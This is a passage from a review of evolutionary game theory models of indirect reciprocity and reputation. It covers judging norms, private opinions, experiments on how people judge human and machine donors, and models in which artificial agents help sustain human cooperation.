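Simple standing lies between image scoring and stern judging, but much closer to image scoring. As under L1, observers who disagree about a recipient still agree about a donor who helps. They can disagree about a donor who refuses, but refusals are rare when 96% of opinions are good. Two given observers disagree about a refused recipient in only about one encounter in 400.

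The more lenient rule does create a few outcasts, though. Occasionally a donor is among the 2% of agents who think badly of a popular recipient. It refuses to help in good faith, and nearly everyone condemns it. At any time, about 2% of agents are outcasts of this kind, and only 4% of observers think well of them. Under stern judging nobody is this unpopular, because about half the population thinks well of each agent. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki note the paradox that the more lenient rule produces the agents with the worst reputations.

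High agreement is not enough for cooperation. Observers agree that nearly everyone is bad under shunning, and under image scoring they agree that only a particular half of the population is good. Action-based judging prevents opinions from diverging but does not help agents who lose their good reputation through justified defection.

### The leading eight with private opinions

In the table, everyone already follows the same rule. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) asked whether the leading eight would become common, and how much agents would then cooperate. They simulated 50 agents, with b = 5 and c = 1. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor did, and every other agent had a 90% chance of seeing it. Anyone who saw an act had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse.

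A population with 2,500 opinions has 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible states, so Hilbe and colleagues could not calculate payoffs exactly. They estimated the payoffs from simulations, usually of two million encounters, and then let agents copy whoever earned more. Each of the eight pairs of judging and action rules competed separately against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The table shows how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

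| Pair | Leading-eight pair | Unconditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7 (Staying) | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| L8 (Judging) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

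L3 to L6 fail because, as described in the last section, a bad agent can become good by refusing another bad agent. In populations split equally among followers of one of these four pairs, cooperators and defectors, the followers thought well of between 31% and 50% of the defectors. Once defectors had taken over, no other strategy had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of displacing them. This is why simple standing almost never appears in these simulations, even though it can produce 96% good opinions in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis.

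The 50% for L8 is not a success either, because its followers come to think everyone is bad and never help, just like defectors. L1 and L7 go through the same cycle with cooperators and defectors as the discriminators of 1998. Only L2 can persist against both cooperators and defectors, but cooperation rarely exceeded 65% even when L2 was common. In populations made up only of L2 agents, cooperation fell below 70% once the chance of misreading an act rose above 5%, even if every agent saw every act.

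To find out why, Hilbe and colleagues also analysed what follows from a single disagreement. At the start, all agents think well of each other, except that one thinks another is bad. No one makes any further mistakes. Under L1 and L3, all agents always come to think well of each other again, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the population's size. These norms count every act of help as good, so an agent with a bad reputation only has to help someone to recover. Under L2 and L5, the population also recovers, but more slowly. Helping the disputed agent looks wrong to whoever thinks it is bad, so one disagreement can cause others before it is resolved.

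Under L6 and L8 the population may not recover at all. With N agents, there is a 1/N chance, or 2% for 50 agents, that it ends with one agent thinking all the others are bad and all the others thinking that agent is bad. Slow recovery is a bigger problem. Recovery takes about 175 encounters on average, and at the error rate in the main simulations about two agents misread each act, so roughly 400 new mistakes would occur before the population recovered from the first.

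These results are discouraging even though the test was fairly easy, with only two rival strategies. L2 sometimes lost to variants that differed from it in a single entry.

### Every rule against every other

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, tested a much larger set of challengers. They paired judging rules up to third order with action rules that depend only on the recipient's reputation, which gave 258 strategies after they removed pairs that differ only by swapped labels. They assumed a very large population in which everyone used one strategy, introduced a single agent using a different one, and calculated whether the newcomer did better. Unlike the challengers in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search, the newcomer also judged by its own rule.

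Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies resisted every challenger, whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start. So did 38 strategies that rarely or never help. In all 15 cooperative strategies, a good donor who helps remains good even if the recipient is bad. Stern judging is not among them, since it judges a donor who helps a bad recipient to be bad. It fails even without errors because the agents start with different opinions and it does not bring them together.

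In all 15, refusing a good recipient can also give a donor a bad reputation, but they differ in when it does. In four, including simple standing, any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. Defectors then get no help, and the strategy is stable whenever b > c. In seven others, a good donor who refuses becomes bad, but a bad donor who refuses becomes good. A constant defector is therefore good half the time and collects b/2 on average. Cooperators earn b − c, so the strategy is stable only if b > 2c. In the remaining four, a defector's reputation stays roughly where it began. If 90% of opinions were good at the start, the strategy is stable only if b > 10c.

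When errors occurred, unconditional defection was the only strategy that resisted every challenger. Misjudgments make the cooperative agents help one another less often, and these agents may help a newcomer with slightly different standards more than they help each other.

However, a strategy fails the stability test if even one newcomer has the slightest advantage over it, so Perret and colleagues also looked at how large the advantages were. With b = 20c and errors, one of the 15 strategies outperformed most challengers by a wider margin than unconditional defection did. Such a strategy might still be common much of the time in a finite population, where chance affects some of the outcomes.

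### Forgiveness in judging and in acting

Forgiveness is an obvious remedy. In direct reciprocity, occasionally overlooking a defection stops one mistake from setting off endless retaliation. Laura Schmid and colleagues tried the same idea with the leading eight in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. An agent that judges generously sometimes records a donor as good when the donor is bad under its rule, and one that acts generously sometimes helps when its rule is to refuse.

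They simulated 30 L1 agents, 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 unconditional defectors, and measured how accurately the L1 agents judged. In simulations where agents could misread an act, the chance of misreading was 5%. The chance of generosity in judging was also 5%.

| Condition | L1 agents think one another bad | L1 agents think defectors good |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, no generosity | 0% | 0% |
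| Generosity in judging only | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Errors only | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Errors and generosity in judging | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Errors and generosity in acting | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generosity in judging made matters worse, and in the evolutionary simulations it let defectors invade. An observer who forgives a defector judges it to be good, and therefore judges anyone who keeps refusing to cooperate with it to be bad. When only one observer forgives, this has the same effect as an error.

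Generosity in acting does less harm under L1 than under stern judging, because all observers approve of help under L1, while under stern judging anyone who thinks the recipient is bad condemns it. Even where generosity in acting was beneficial, it never produced full cooperation.

Forgiveness works better with image scoring. According to Schmid and colleagues, earlier work had shown that "Generous Scoring" is stable although plain image scoring is not. The payoff formula from the public case shows what this depends on. If discriminators help a bad recipient with probability p, a good reputation raises an agent's chance of being helped by only 1 − p. With 2% of verdicts reversed and no execution errors, each extra act of help changes the helper's payoff by

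0.96 × b × (1 − p) − c

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is zero when p is about 0.65. All strategies then earn the same, so no newcomer can do better, and donors help in about 99% of encounters. This is much like the earlier mixture of 35% discriminators and 65% unconditional cooperators, except that each agent now acts sometimes as a discriminator and sometimes as an unconditional cooperator.

This is probably the best case for action-based judging when opinions are private, but it depends on agents having the right level of forgiveness. If they are more forgiving, defecting does better, and if they are less forgiving, helping everyone does better. Even at the right level, newcomers only tie with the residents, so chance could still move the population away from it.

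### Finer scales, gossip and personal experience

A finer scale of reputation might also help. Private judging can split a population into subgroups that cooperate little with each other. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* starts from this problem and concludes that opinions more nuanced than good and bad can keep indirect reciprocity stable when information is imperfect.

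More detailed records might reduce the damage from errors. Suppose that an observer using image scoring keeps the last three verdicts on each agent and goes by the majority. If an agent behaves consistently and the observer reverses 2% of verdicts, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. However, an agent that starts defecting keeps its good reputation until the observer has recorded two refusals.

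Observers could also talk to each other. Joshua Plotkin, a University of Pennsylvania professor quoted by the John Templeton Foundation, says that people with different views of someone "punish what the other sees as blameless", and that talking privately reduces these mismatches. Hilbe's group had some numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation, according to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018).

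A calculation for two observers gives a rough idea of how much discussion stern judging would need. If, after each round, they discuss a tenth of the agents they disagree about, and in each case one adopts the other's opinion, their agreement settles at 79% instead of 50%. If they discuss half of these agents, it settles at 96%.

Cooperation rises almost as fast. Under stern judging, a donor looks good to an observer when the two share an opinion of the recipient, so greater agreement means better reputations. If all pairs of agents settled their differences at these rates, donors would help in about 78% and 95% of encounters. An institution or machine whose verdicts everyone adopted would settle every disagreement at once. But when two observers settle a disagreement, the one who was right may give way. Both are then wrong about the agent, and neither has any reason to reconsider.

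*Reputation or personal experience?* describes agent-based simulations of tolerant integrated reciprocity, a strategy that combines reputation with first-hand experience. An agent using it helps unless the recipient has a bad reputation and has also defected against that agent. This strategy maintained cooperation under a wider range of judging rules than strategies based on reputation alone, and its advantage grew as errors became more common. It was especially robust when combined with a Standing rule.

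Refusing help only when both reputation and personal experience are bad makes wrongful refusals much rarer. If an agent's reputation is wrongly bad 4% of the time and personal experience misleads 2% of the time, independently, then both are wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. But the strategy only works between partners who have met before. A defector that always meets strangers would receive help from each of them at least once, however bad its reputation. Indirect reciprocity was meant to explain cooperation among strangers, but this strategy is most useful among agents who meet repeatedly, where cooperation is easier to explain.

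### Judging the agent who receives help

In all the models so far, observers update their opinion of the donor but not of the recipient. Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues model observers who update their opinions of both from the same encounter in *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Kobe University's summary of the study includes an example from Tham: if Alice sees Bob help Charlie, she may infer that Charlie deserves help, or at least that Bob thinks so.

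The most effective rule for judging recipients, "recipient image scoring", was also very simple. A recipient who is helped becomes good, and one who is refused help becomes bad. As in ordinary image scoring, the judgment depends only on what the donor did, but here it applies to the recipient, who did nothing.

To see how this repairs disagreements, suppose that X and Y disagree about C, and both see a donor choose whether to help C. The donor's choice reveals its own opinion of C, which both observers adopt. They now think C is good if the donor helped and bad if it refused. Either way, they stop disagreeing about C without communicating, unless one of them makes a mistake.

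Adding this rule to stern judging changes the earlier arithmetic a good deal. Suppose that agents are donors and recipients equally often, that observers judge the donor by the recipient's reputation before the act, and that they reverse 2% of all verdicts. The two observers' latest opinion of an agent is then equally likely to come from its turn as recipient, when they agree with probability 0.9608, or from its turn as donor, when the stern-judging equation applies. Agreement settles where

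q = ½ × 0.9608 + ½ × [0.9608q + 0.0392(1 − q)]

which gives q ≈ 0.93, compared with 0.50 under stern judging alone. Donors would help in about 89% of encounters instead of 50%. These estimates are for a population in which everyone already follows the combined rule, and they leave open whether a newcomer could invade it.

Tham and colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to test more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative. All 61 updated the reputations of recipients as well as donors in some way, though not necessarily through recipient image scoring. This contrasts sharply with Perret and colleagues' finding that no cooperative strategy stayed stable once there were errors. Updating recipients' reputations also requires less of the agents than gossip or a public institution, since they only need to draw a second conclusion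 from something they have already seen. Tham and colleagues do not think this makes the other mechanisms unnecessary, and suggest that all of these mechanisms might have evolved in tandem.

The same process could also make exclusion persist. Suppose B mistakenly thinks C is bad, while everyone else thinks C is good, and B refuses to help C. Under ordinary stern judging, the others blame B and still think well of C. With recipient image scoring, they blame B but also come to think C is bad. Nearly everyone now shares B's mistake, so the next donor will probably refuse C too, and each further refusal reinforces C's bad reputation.

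To recover, C usually has to become a donor and help somebody good, unless it meets a donor who still thinks well of it. If C is a donor in half of its encounters, it waits two encounters on average for its turn. If C often needs help and can give it in only one encounter out of ten, it waits ten on average. The rule is therefore hardest on agents that can rarely give help, and these may be the ones that need it most.

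The opposite danger is that two agents who help only each other would raise each other's reputation every time, since receiving help from an accomplice counts as much as receiving it from anyone else. A test against isolated newcomers would not reveal this, because they have no accomplices.

Tham warns that the tendency could contribute to bullying if people treat someone badly simply because they see others doing so. She thinks people often judge someone by how others treat that person, but says that whether reputations really form this way is a question for future research.

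## Experiments on how people judge other people and machines

Tham's open question about how reputations actually form applies to most of the rules discussed so far, because modellers chose them for their effects on cooperation, not because anyone had seen people use them. Experiments do show, however, that people respond to reputation. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an early test by Wedekind and Milinski, in which eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. A donor could pay 2 francs to give another player 4, after seeing all of that player's past choices as a donor. In seven of the eight groups, the players who received money had better records on average than those who received nothing.

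This result fits image scoring and simple standing equally well, because helpful people do well under both. The two rules give different judgments only of someone who has refused to help a person with a bad record.

### Games with a player who never helps

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed a game to test how people treat someone who has refused to help a refuser. They formed 23 groups, each with six ordinary players and a seventh whom they had secretly told to refuse every time. Under both image scoring and simple standing, the others should refuse to help this seventh player, but their refusal then counts against them only under image scoring.

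Over 16 rounds, the other players penalised these people almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than simple standing predicts. The refusers seem to have expected this, because they compensated by refusing other players less often. In 12 of the groups, players could also see how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, but this made no obvious difference, probably because everyone had already watched all the earlier rounds.

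*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* offers a practical explanation. Since each reputation can depend on earlier ones, an observer who misses one encounter may be unable to tell whether a refusal to help was justified. But an image score of +15 is still positive if the observer missed a few rounds.

Later games gave more mixed results, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) summarises several of them. In a game by Ule and colleagues, 140 people could pay a small fee to find out more about the circumstances of a recipient's earlier choices. Roughly twice as many players followed image scoring as standing in both versions of the game (50% and 25% in one, 39.5% and 17.1% in the other). In a game by Swakman and colleagues with 160 people, about 30% took account of whom a recipient had previously helped or refused when this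 information was free, but only about 10% did when it cost money.

Players in Swakman's game were mainly interested in the circumstances of refusals, and they often rewarded people who had refused a defector. Okada and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among 152 people who unknowingly played against a computer program. Participants tended to help a recipient who had helped someone, regardless of whom, but if the recipient had refused someone, they were more inclined to check whether the refusal was justified. This resembles L1, under which helping is always good and only refusals need investigating.

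Researchers disagree on how to read some of these results. *Reputation, a universal currency* cites a game by Bolton and colleagues as similar to the 2001 experiment. Tateishi and Imada cite the same 192-player game as evidence that people do use recipient-sensitive rules. By their account, cooperation was highest when players had information about a recipient's earlier partners, and people who had refused a bad recipient got more help than people who had refused a good one.

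### Neither good nor bad

Games show whom people help, but only indirectly what they think of a refusal. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people directly, using vignettes (short written scenarios). They ran three experiments in Japan, each with a different group of 200 people. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In the second, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice, and in the third, a player in an economic game hopes for a donation. The person seeking help has either a good or a bad reputation, and the other person either helps or refuses.

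Participants rated how reliable and likeable the donor was and how much sympathy they felt for them. The three ratings add up to a score between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9. These are the median scores:

| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Economic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
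| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

People rated donors who helped a bad recipient almost as highly as those who helped a good one, which is hard to reconcile with stern judging or shunning. But people rated justified defection exactly at the midpoint in all three experiments.

Scores for justified defection clustered around the median of 9. The middle half of participants gave it between 9 and 11 in the night-shift scenario, between 9 and 10 in the advice scenario, and between 8 and 10 in the game. A mixture of simple standing and image scoring would instead have split participants into some who approved and some who condemned. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withheld judgment, although they say that a neutral score could also mean "don't know".

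The scenarios do not match the theory exactly. Participants rated what kind of person the donor was, rather than whether the refusal was right. In the advice scenario, the bad recipient talks behind people's backs and forces opinions on them, but has not refused anyone help.

A neutral score for a donor with no previous reputation is also ambiguous because the refusal could either make any donor neutral or leave the donor's reputation as it was. The later experiment with 18 scenarios, in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, can distinguish these because it also varied the donors' reputations. It collected 1,850 responses, about 100 per scenario. Helping moved a donor one step up a scale of bad, neutral and good. Refusing moved a donor one step down, unless the recipient was bad, in which case the donor's reputation stayed the same.

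The evidence favours the second interpretation, although the experiment's design probably contributed to this result. Participants rated how reliable and likeable a good donor was just after reading that she worked hard and that they liked her. If they had no strong feelings about her refusal, their rating would stay close to that description.

### Does group membership matter?

Tateishi and Imada tested whether people save effort by tracking recipients' reputations only within their own group. They divided 604 people in Japan into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors in an economic game on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The scenarios covered every combination of the donor's group, the recipient's group, the donor's act and the recipient's reputation.

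For pairs from the same group, donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one (95% credible interval 14 to 18). Donors who helped a good recipient scored only about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one (2 to 6). People again rated justified defection as roughly neutral. They therefore used the recipient's reputation mainly to judge refusals, as in the games by Swakman and Okada.

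Group membership mattered less than Tateishi and Imada had predicted. When donors helped, the recipient's reputation made about 6 points more difference if both people belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other group (3.3 to 8.8). Tateishi and Imada found no clear difference when donors refused. They had registered the hypothesis in advance but changed the planned statistical analysis, so the 6-point effect deserves some caution. Participants took recipients' reputations into account in both groups, so the results do not suggest that they were saving effort by ignoring outsiders.

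### What a neutral verdict does to the theory

Under all of the leading eight norms, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good. If people don't approve of this justified defection, that seems to be a problem for all eight norms, though how serious a problem depends on what "neutral" means.

Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, that nobody makes mistakes, and that A, who is good, meets B, who is bad. A will be a recipient next. If A helps B, A loses 1 and later gets 3, for a total of 2. If A refuses and keeps a good reputation, A gets 3. So under the theory, refusing doesn't have to improve A's reputation, as long as it doesn't harm it. But if refusing makes A neutral, and later donors help neutral people with probability p, A can expect only 3p. Refusing is then better only if p is more than two thirds, or 1 − c/b in general. This second case may be closer to what happened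 in the 2001 game, where players who refused to help the seventh player got less help afterwards.

If people do leave reputations unchanged, their judgments match L1 well. Participants did not let a bad donor regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent. Stern judging and simple standing both allow this, which helped defectors in the simulations with private opinions.

People's judgments differed from L1 mainly in using three labels, and *Gradual reputation dynamics* models the effect of this. In the model, everyone judges by the rule found in the experiment, reputations are public, and nobody misjudges. Agents choose among eight ways of treating good, neutral and bad recipients, again with b = 3 and c = 1. When donors failed to help 2% of the time and random strategies entered the population at a rate of 2%, most agents came to help both good and neutral recipients, and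 cooperation came close to 100%.

With 5% failures and a 1% rate of new strategies, the population instead got stuck on a strategy of helping only neutral recipients. The three labels were then about equally common, so donors helped in only about a third of encounters. This strategy is hard to displace because agents who always help become good and agents who never help become bad, so neither gets help. Nearly full cooperation is therefore possible when justified defection is judged neutral, but it is not guaranteed.

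### From ratings to behaviour

A vignette can isolate one feature of an encounter, which is difficult in a live game. In a cooperative group, justified defection is rare because few recipients are bad, so a game may produce only a few cases. A vignette can present justified defection to hundreds of people while holding everything else constant. However, participants receive all the relevant information without having to gather it, and they have nothing to lose.

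The free information probably makes people look more sensitive to recipients' reputations than they would be in a repeated game. Before rating each donor, Tateishi and Imada's participants had to correctly answer questions about what the donor had done and how the recipient had behaved, so nobody could overlook the recipient's record. Players in the 2001 game had to remember several people's records while making their own decisions, and Tateishi and Imada suggest that this extra mental effort might explain why the results differ. Swakman's game supports this, since putting a price on the information reduced the share of players who used it from 30% to 10%.

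How people rate a donor may also differ from how they would treat that donor. Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would donate to each donor if they met in the game. The answers matched the ratings for donors who had helped, but not for donors who had refused. Participants rated someone who had refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than someone who had refused a bad one, yet they were more willing to give to the person who had refused a good recipient. In the statistical model, the odds of giving to that person were about three times as high.

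Tateishi and Imada did not expect this result and do not claim to understand it. They speculate that participants disliked extremely generous people, as Japanese participants had in another study, and so might have found refusing them more forgivable. But that dislike would not explain why participants were also much more willing to give to donors who had helped a very generous recipient than to donors who had helped a bad one. The question was also hypothetical and involved no money. Until someone repeats it with real payments, the result is a reason not to treat ratings as predictions of who will receive help.

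"Good" may also be too vague to describe people's judgments. In an earlier vignette experiment by Mashima and Takahashi, with 282 participants, people thought that helping a bad recipient was more generous but less socially appropriate than helping a good one. A model with one label for each agent has to combine these two judgments, although a donor deciding whether to help may care about only one of them.

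### When the actor is a machine

In their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues compared people's judgments of humans and machines using matched scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. Their conclusion is usually summarized as people judging humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. An act is distinct from both its outcome and the intention behind it, so judging machines by their outcomes is not the same as judging them by their acts, though the two are easily confused.

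This difference doesn't show up in the donation game, because helping always produces a benefit and refusing never does. It would show up if a donor sent a payment that never arrived. Observers who care about intentions or about the act of sending would approve of the donor, but those who care only about outcomes would not. In justified defection, the donor refuses to help and the recipient gets nothing, so only the donor's reason for refusing can excuse it. If people ignored machines' reasons, they would not excuse a machine for justified defection.

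Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, varied the outcome and the agent's knowledge while keeping the act the same. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Either a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed. Each of 513 participants in the United States read one of the 12 versions.

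Participants rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7. Stuart and Kneer measured the size of each effect by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain:

| Factor | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether harm followed | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Human, company or robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |

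The agent's knowledge affected ratings far more than anything else did, and to a similar extent for all three kinds of agent. The four robot versions would have received the same ratings if people had judged the robot by its act alone, and the weather would have made a large difference if they had judged it by the outcome. Participants were also about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say that the human did, even when they could choose a more cautious phrase such as "had information".

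The robot did get somewhat less blame than the human or the company, mainly when people fell ill. A robot that knew about the pollution got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this an "inverse outcome effect" and favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a responsible human behind the machine. The evidence for this reversal is thin, because each version had only about 43 people and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

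These results show that people can judge a machine by more than its acts, which matters for models that assume people judge machines by acts alone. They do not refute Hidalgo's conclusion, since they come from one story, which stated what the robot knew. Real observers would often have to guess what a machine knows, and might instead judge it by what they can see. The story is also about causing harm rather than refusing help, and the victims have no reputations, so it does not show whether people would excuse a machine for refusing to help someone bad.

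In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each round with a new partner who was either a person or a language-model agent. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which is called the "machine penalty". Fair agents overcame this penalty, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. If people rewarded machines simply for helping, the altruistic agents should have done best. Because each round had a new partner, the game did not test whether a particular machine could build up a reputation.

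Nationality may also matter. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 397 participants in Japan with 403 in the United States who played a game of trust with human or AI partners. The vignette experiments on justified defection all used participants recruited in Japan, while Stuart and Kneer recruited in the United States, so the two sets of results may not describe the same population.

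### Accepting a machine's verdict

A machine can also be the judge, and if people accepted its verdicts, it could give them the shared opinions that stern judging requires. In three experiments, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people's reactions to such verdicts depended partly on their attitude to AI and partly on whether the verdict fitted their moral and political values. People may therefore accept an AI's verdict because they already agree with it.

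In 2025, Yamamoto and Suzuki tried to avoid this problem by using justified defection, on which most people have no firm opinion. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes their two experiments. In the first, participants read about an employee who refused to help a colleague with a bad reputation, and most again gave a nearly neutral rating. They then saw a manager's verdict that the refusal was good or bad. Participants were slightly less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one, but whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

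In the second experiment, participants saw two evaluators disagree about the refusal. The evaluators were a human and an AI, two humans, or two AIs. Participants showed a clear preference only when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad. In that case, they preferred the AI's verdict. They showed no clear preference when these verdicts were reversed.

Yamamoto and Suzuki suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule. They call this explanation tentative, since they did not measure how participants saw the evaluators' motives. A simpler possible explanation is that participants slightly preferred AI evaluators and slightly preferred positive verdicts. These preferences would add up when the AI approved and cancel out when the human did, and either might be too small to detect alone.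 There was already some sign of the preference for positive verdicts in the first experiment.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* studied a different kind of judgment with a larger sample. About 1,700 Japanese participants in each of two experiments decided sentences in murder cases, and they were no more likely to defer to a human judge than to an AI. An AI evaluator might therefore be about as acceptable as a human one. But these participants gave up nothing by accepting a verdict on paper, and Yamamoto and Suzuki's participants did not have to decide whether to help the employee afterwards. An AI's approval could sustain justified defection only if people kept helping someone whose refusal they would not have approved of themselves.

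## Models of artificial agents in a human population

A machine can affect people's reputations just by taking part in the game, without announcing any verdicts. It helps some people and refuses others, while onlookers judge both the machine and anyone who deals with it. Alexandre Pires and Fernando Santos of the University of Amsterdam have built two mathematical models of this process. The "people" in both models are simulated agents who tend to copy whatever strategy earns more, while the artificial agents never change strategy.

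### A few machines among a hundred agents

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, start with public reputations. In a population of 100, they vary the share of artificial agents from zero to one half. In each run, all the artificial agents use the same strategy, which is discrimination, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection. People choose among the same three strategies. The main runs use b = 2, c = 1 and error rates of 1%. These values make cooperation hard to achieve, because without artificial agents it fails under every rule when b is less than about 2.5 times c.

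Under simple standing and stern judging, almost the whole population cooperates once discriminating machines make up about 5% of it, or about 15% if b is only 1.1. Under image scoring, cooperation also rises at first, but then falls slightly as more machines join, probably because they add more refusals. Under shunning, the machines make little difference.

Part of the effect comes from people copying machines. Suppose four machines and four people discriminate, and the other 92 people defect. A defector can copy any of the eight discriminators, but only the four people among them can switch to defecting. If both strategies earned the same, people would switch to discriminating twice as often as they switched away from it. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying machines, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern. The rest must therefore come from payoffs, because a good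 reputation is worth more when more partners act on it.

Neither of the other two strategies promotes cooperation among people. A machine that helps everybody adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, so it gives nobody a reason to cooperate. The level of cooperation, not counting the help these machines gave, hardly changed. A small share of machines that always defect was enough to destroy cooperation under every rule, even when the benefit was high.

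In another set of runs, the discriminating machines kept the same label whatever they did. If the label was good, cooperation rose sharply under all four rules, even shunning, because there were always good recipients to help. If the label was bad, a few machines still raised cooperation at b = 2 under every rule except shunning, but larger numbers lowered it. Part of that decline follows from the measure, which counts every act in the population. For example, if half the agents are permanently bad and everyone discriminates, half of all recipients get no help.

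### A machine that many people meet

The second model, from *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025), is a harder test because each person keeps their own opinions. The "punishment dilemma" is the resulting disagreement about which refusals were justified.

The machine is now outside the population of 100 people. In each encounter, a person meets the machine with probability τ (tau) and another person otherwise. There may be one machine or many, but they all share one opinion of each person, as if they used a common database, so they are all wrong about the same people.

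In the model, people judge each other by one of the four standard rules, but they judge the machine by its act alone, which is image scoring. Pires and Santos base this second rule on the work of Hidalgo and colleagues, although the experiment by Stuart and Kneer suggests that people also consider what a machine knows. In the main version of the model, people cannot copy the machine, so it can influence them only through payoffs and reputations.

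The machine never tells anyone its opinions, unlike a public institution or an AI evaluator. It forms them by observing how people treat each other and how they treat the machine itself. In the equations, the machine counts itself as a good recipient, so under all four rules it labels anyone who helps it good and anyone who refuses bad. Human onlookers judge the same act using their own opinions of the machine.

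### One refusal by two standards

Suppose people judge each other by stern judging but judge machines by image scoring. A discriminating machine refuses to help C, who has a bad reputation. Observers who think C is bad would approve if a person had done this, but they label the machine bad.

Suppose D now meets the machine. If D helps, human observers label D bad for helping a bad recipient, while the machine labels D good. If D refuses, people label D good and the machine labels D bad. The machine's justified refusal has therefore given people a reason to refuse to help it, and the machine labels anyone who does so bad. If people had also judged the machine by stern judging, they would have labelled it good, and both they and the machine would have labelled D good for helping.

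Despite this apparent disadvantage, judging by the act can stop disagreements between observers from spreading. Suppose that observer X thinks C is bad and observer Y thinks C is good. Under stern judging, they will also disagree about the machine, and then about D. If both judge the machine by its act, they both label it bad. That may be unfair to the machine, but X and Y agree about it, so they will also agree about D. In a population where most people are good, the machine usually helps, and observers usually share a favourable opinion of it.

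### Separating cooperators from defectors

The table below uses the model's equations to show how much this matters. It assumes that the population consists of unconditional cooperators and one defector, that a discriminating machine takes part in one encounter in ten, and that error rates are 1%. Each cell gives the percentage of people's opinions of a cooperator that are good, followed by the same percentage for the defector.

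| Rule for judging people | No machine | People judge the machine by its act | People judge the machine by the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 98 / 1 | 98 / 1 | 98 / 1 |
| Simple standing | 98 / 3 | 98 / 3 | 98 / 3 |
| Stern judging | 50 / 50 | 74 / 26 | 50 / 50 |
| Shunning | 34 / 1 | 71 / 1 | 23 / 1 |

Under stern judging, a human discriminator cannot tell a cooperator from a defector without the machine. With it, cooperators look good to the discriminator about three times as often as defectors do. The difference is larger in the machine's own records, where 85% of cooperators and 14% of defectors are rated good, because everyone who deals with the machine directly reveals something about their strategy.

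*The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) attributes the wider gap to the machine's ability to take part in more interactions than a person can and to people judging it differently. The stern-judging row shows that more interactions alone do not change people's opinions. If people judge the machine by stern judging, as they judge each other, their disagreements about its partners become disagreements about the machine, and the gap disappears.

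Better labels are useful only if they make cooperation pay. Suppose everyone defects except one person who always helps, with b = 3, c = 1 and no errors. The machine is then the only source of help. The cooperator does better than the defectors if

3 × τ × (difference between their chances of a good label with the machine) > 1

Under image scoring, the cooperator is always good and defectors are always bad, so the difference is 1 and the cooperator needs τ above one third.

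Stern judging makes it harder. The machine watches defectors refuse one another, and labels a defector good for refusing someone it considers bad. If m is the share of defectors with a good label, then

m = (1 − τ)(1 − m)

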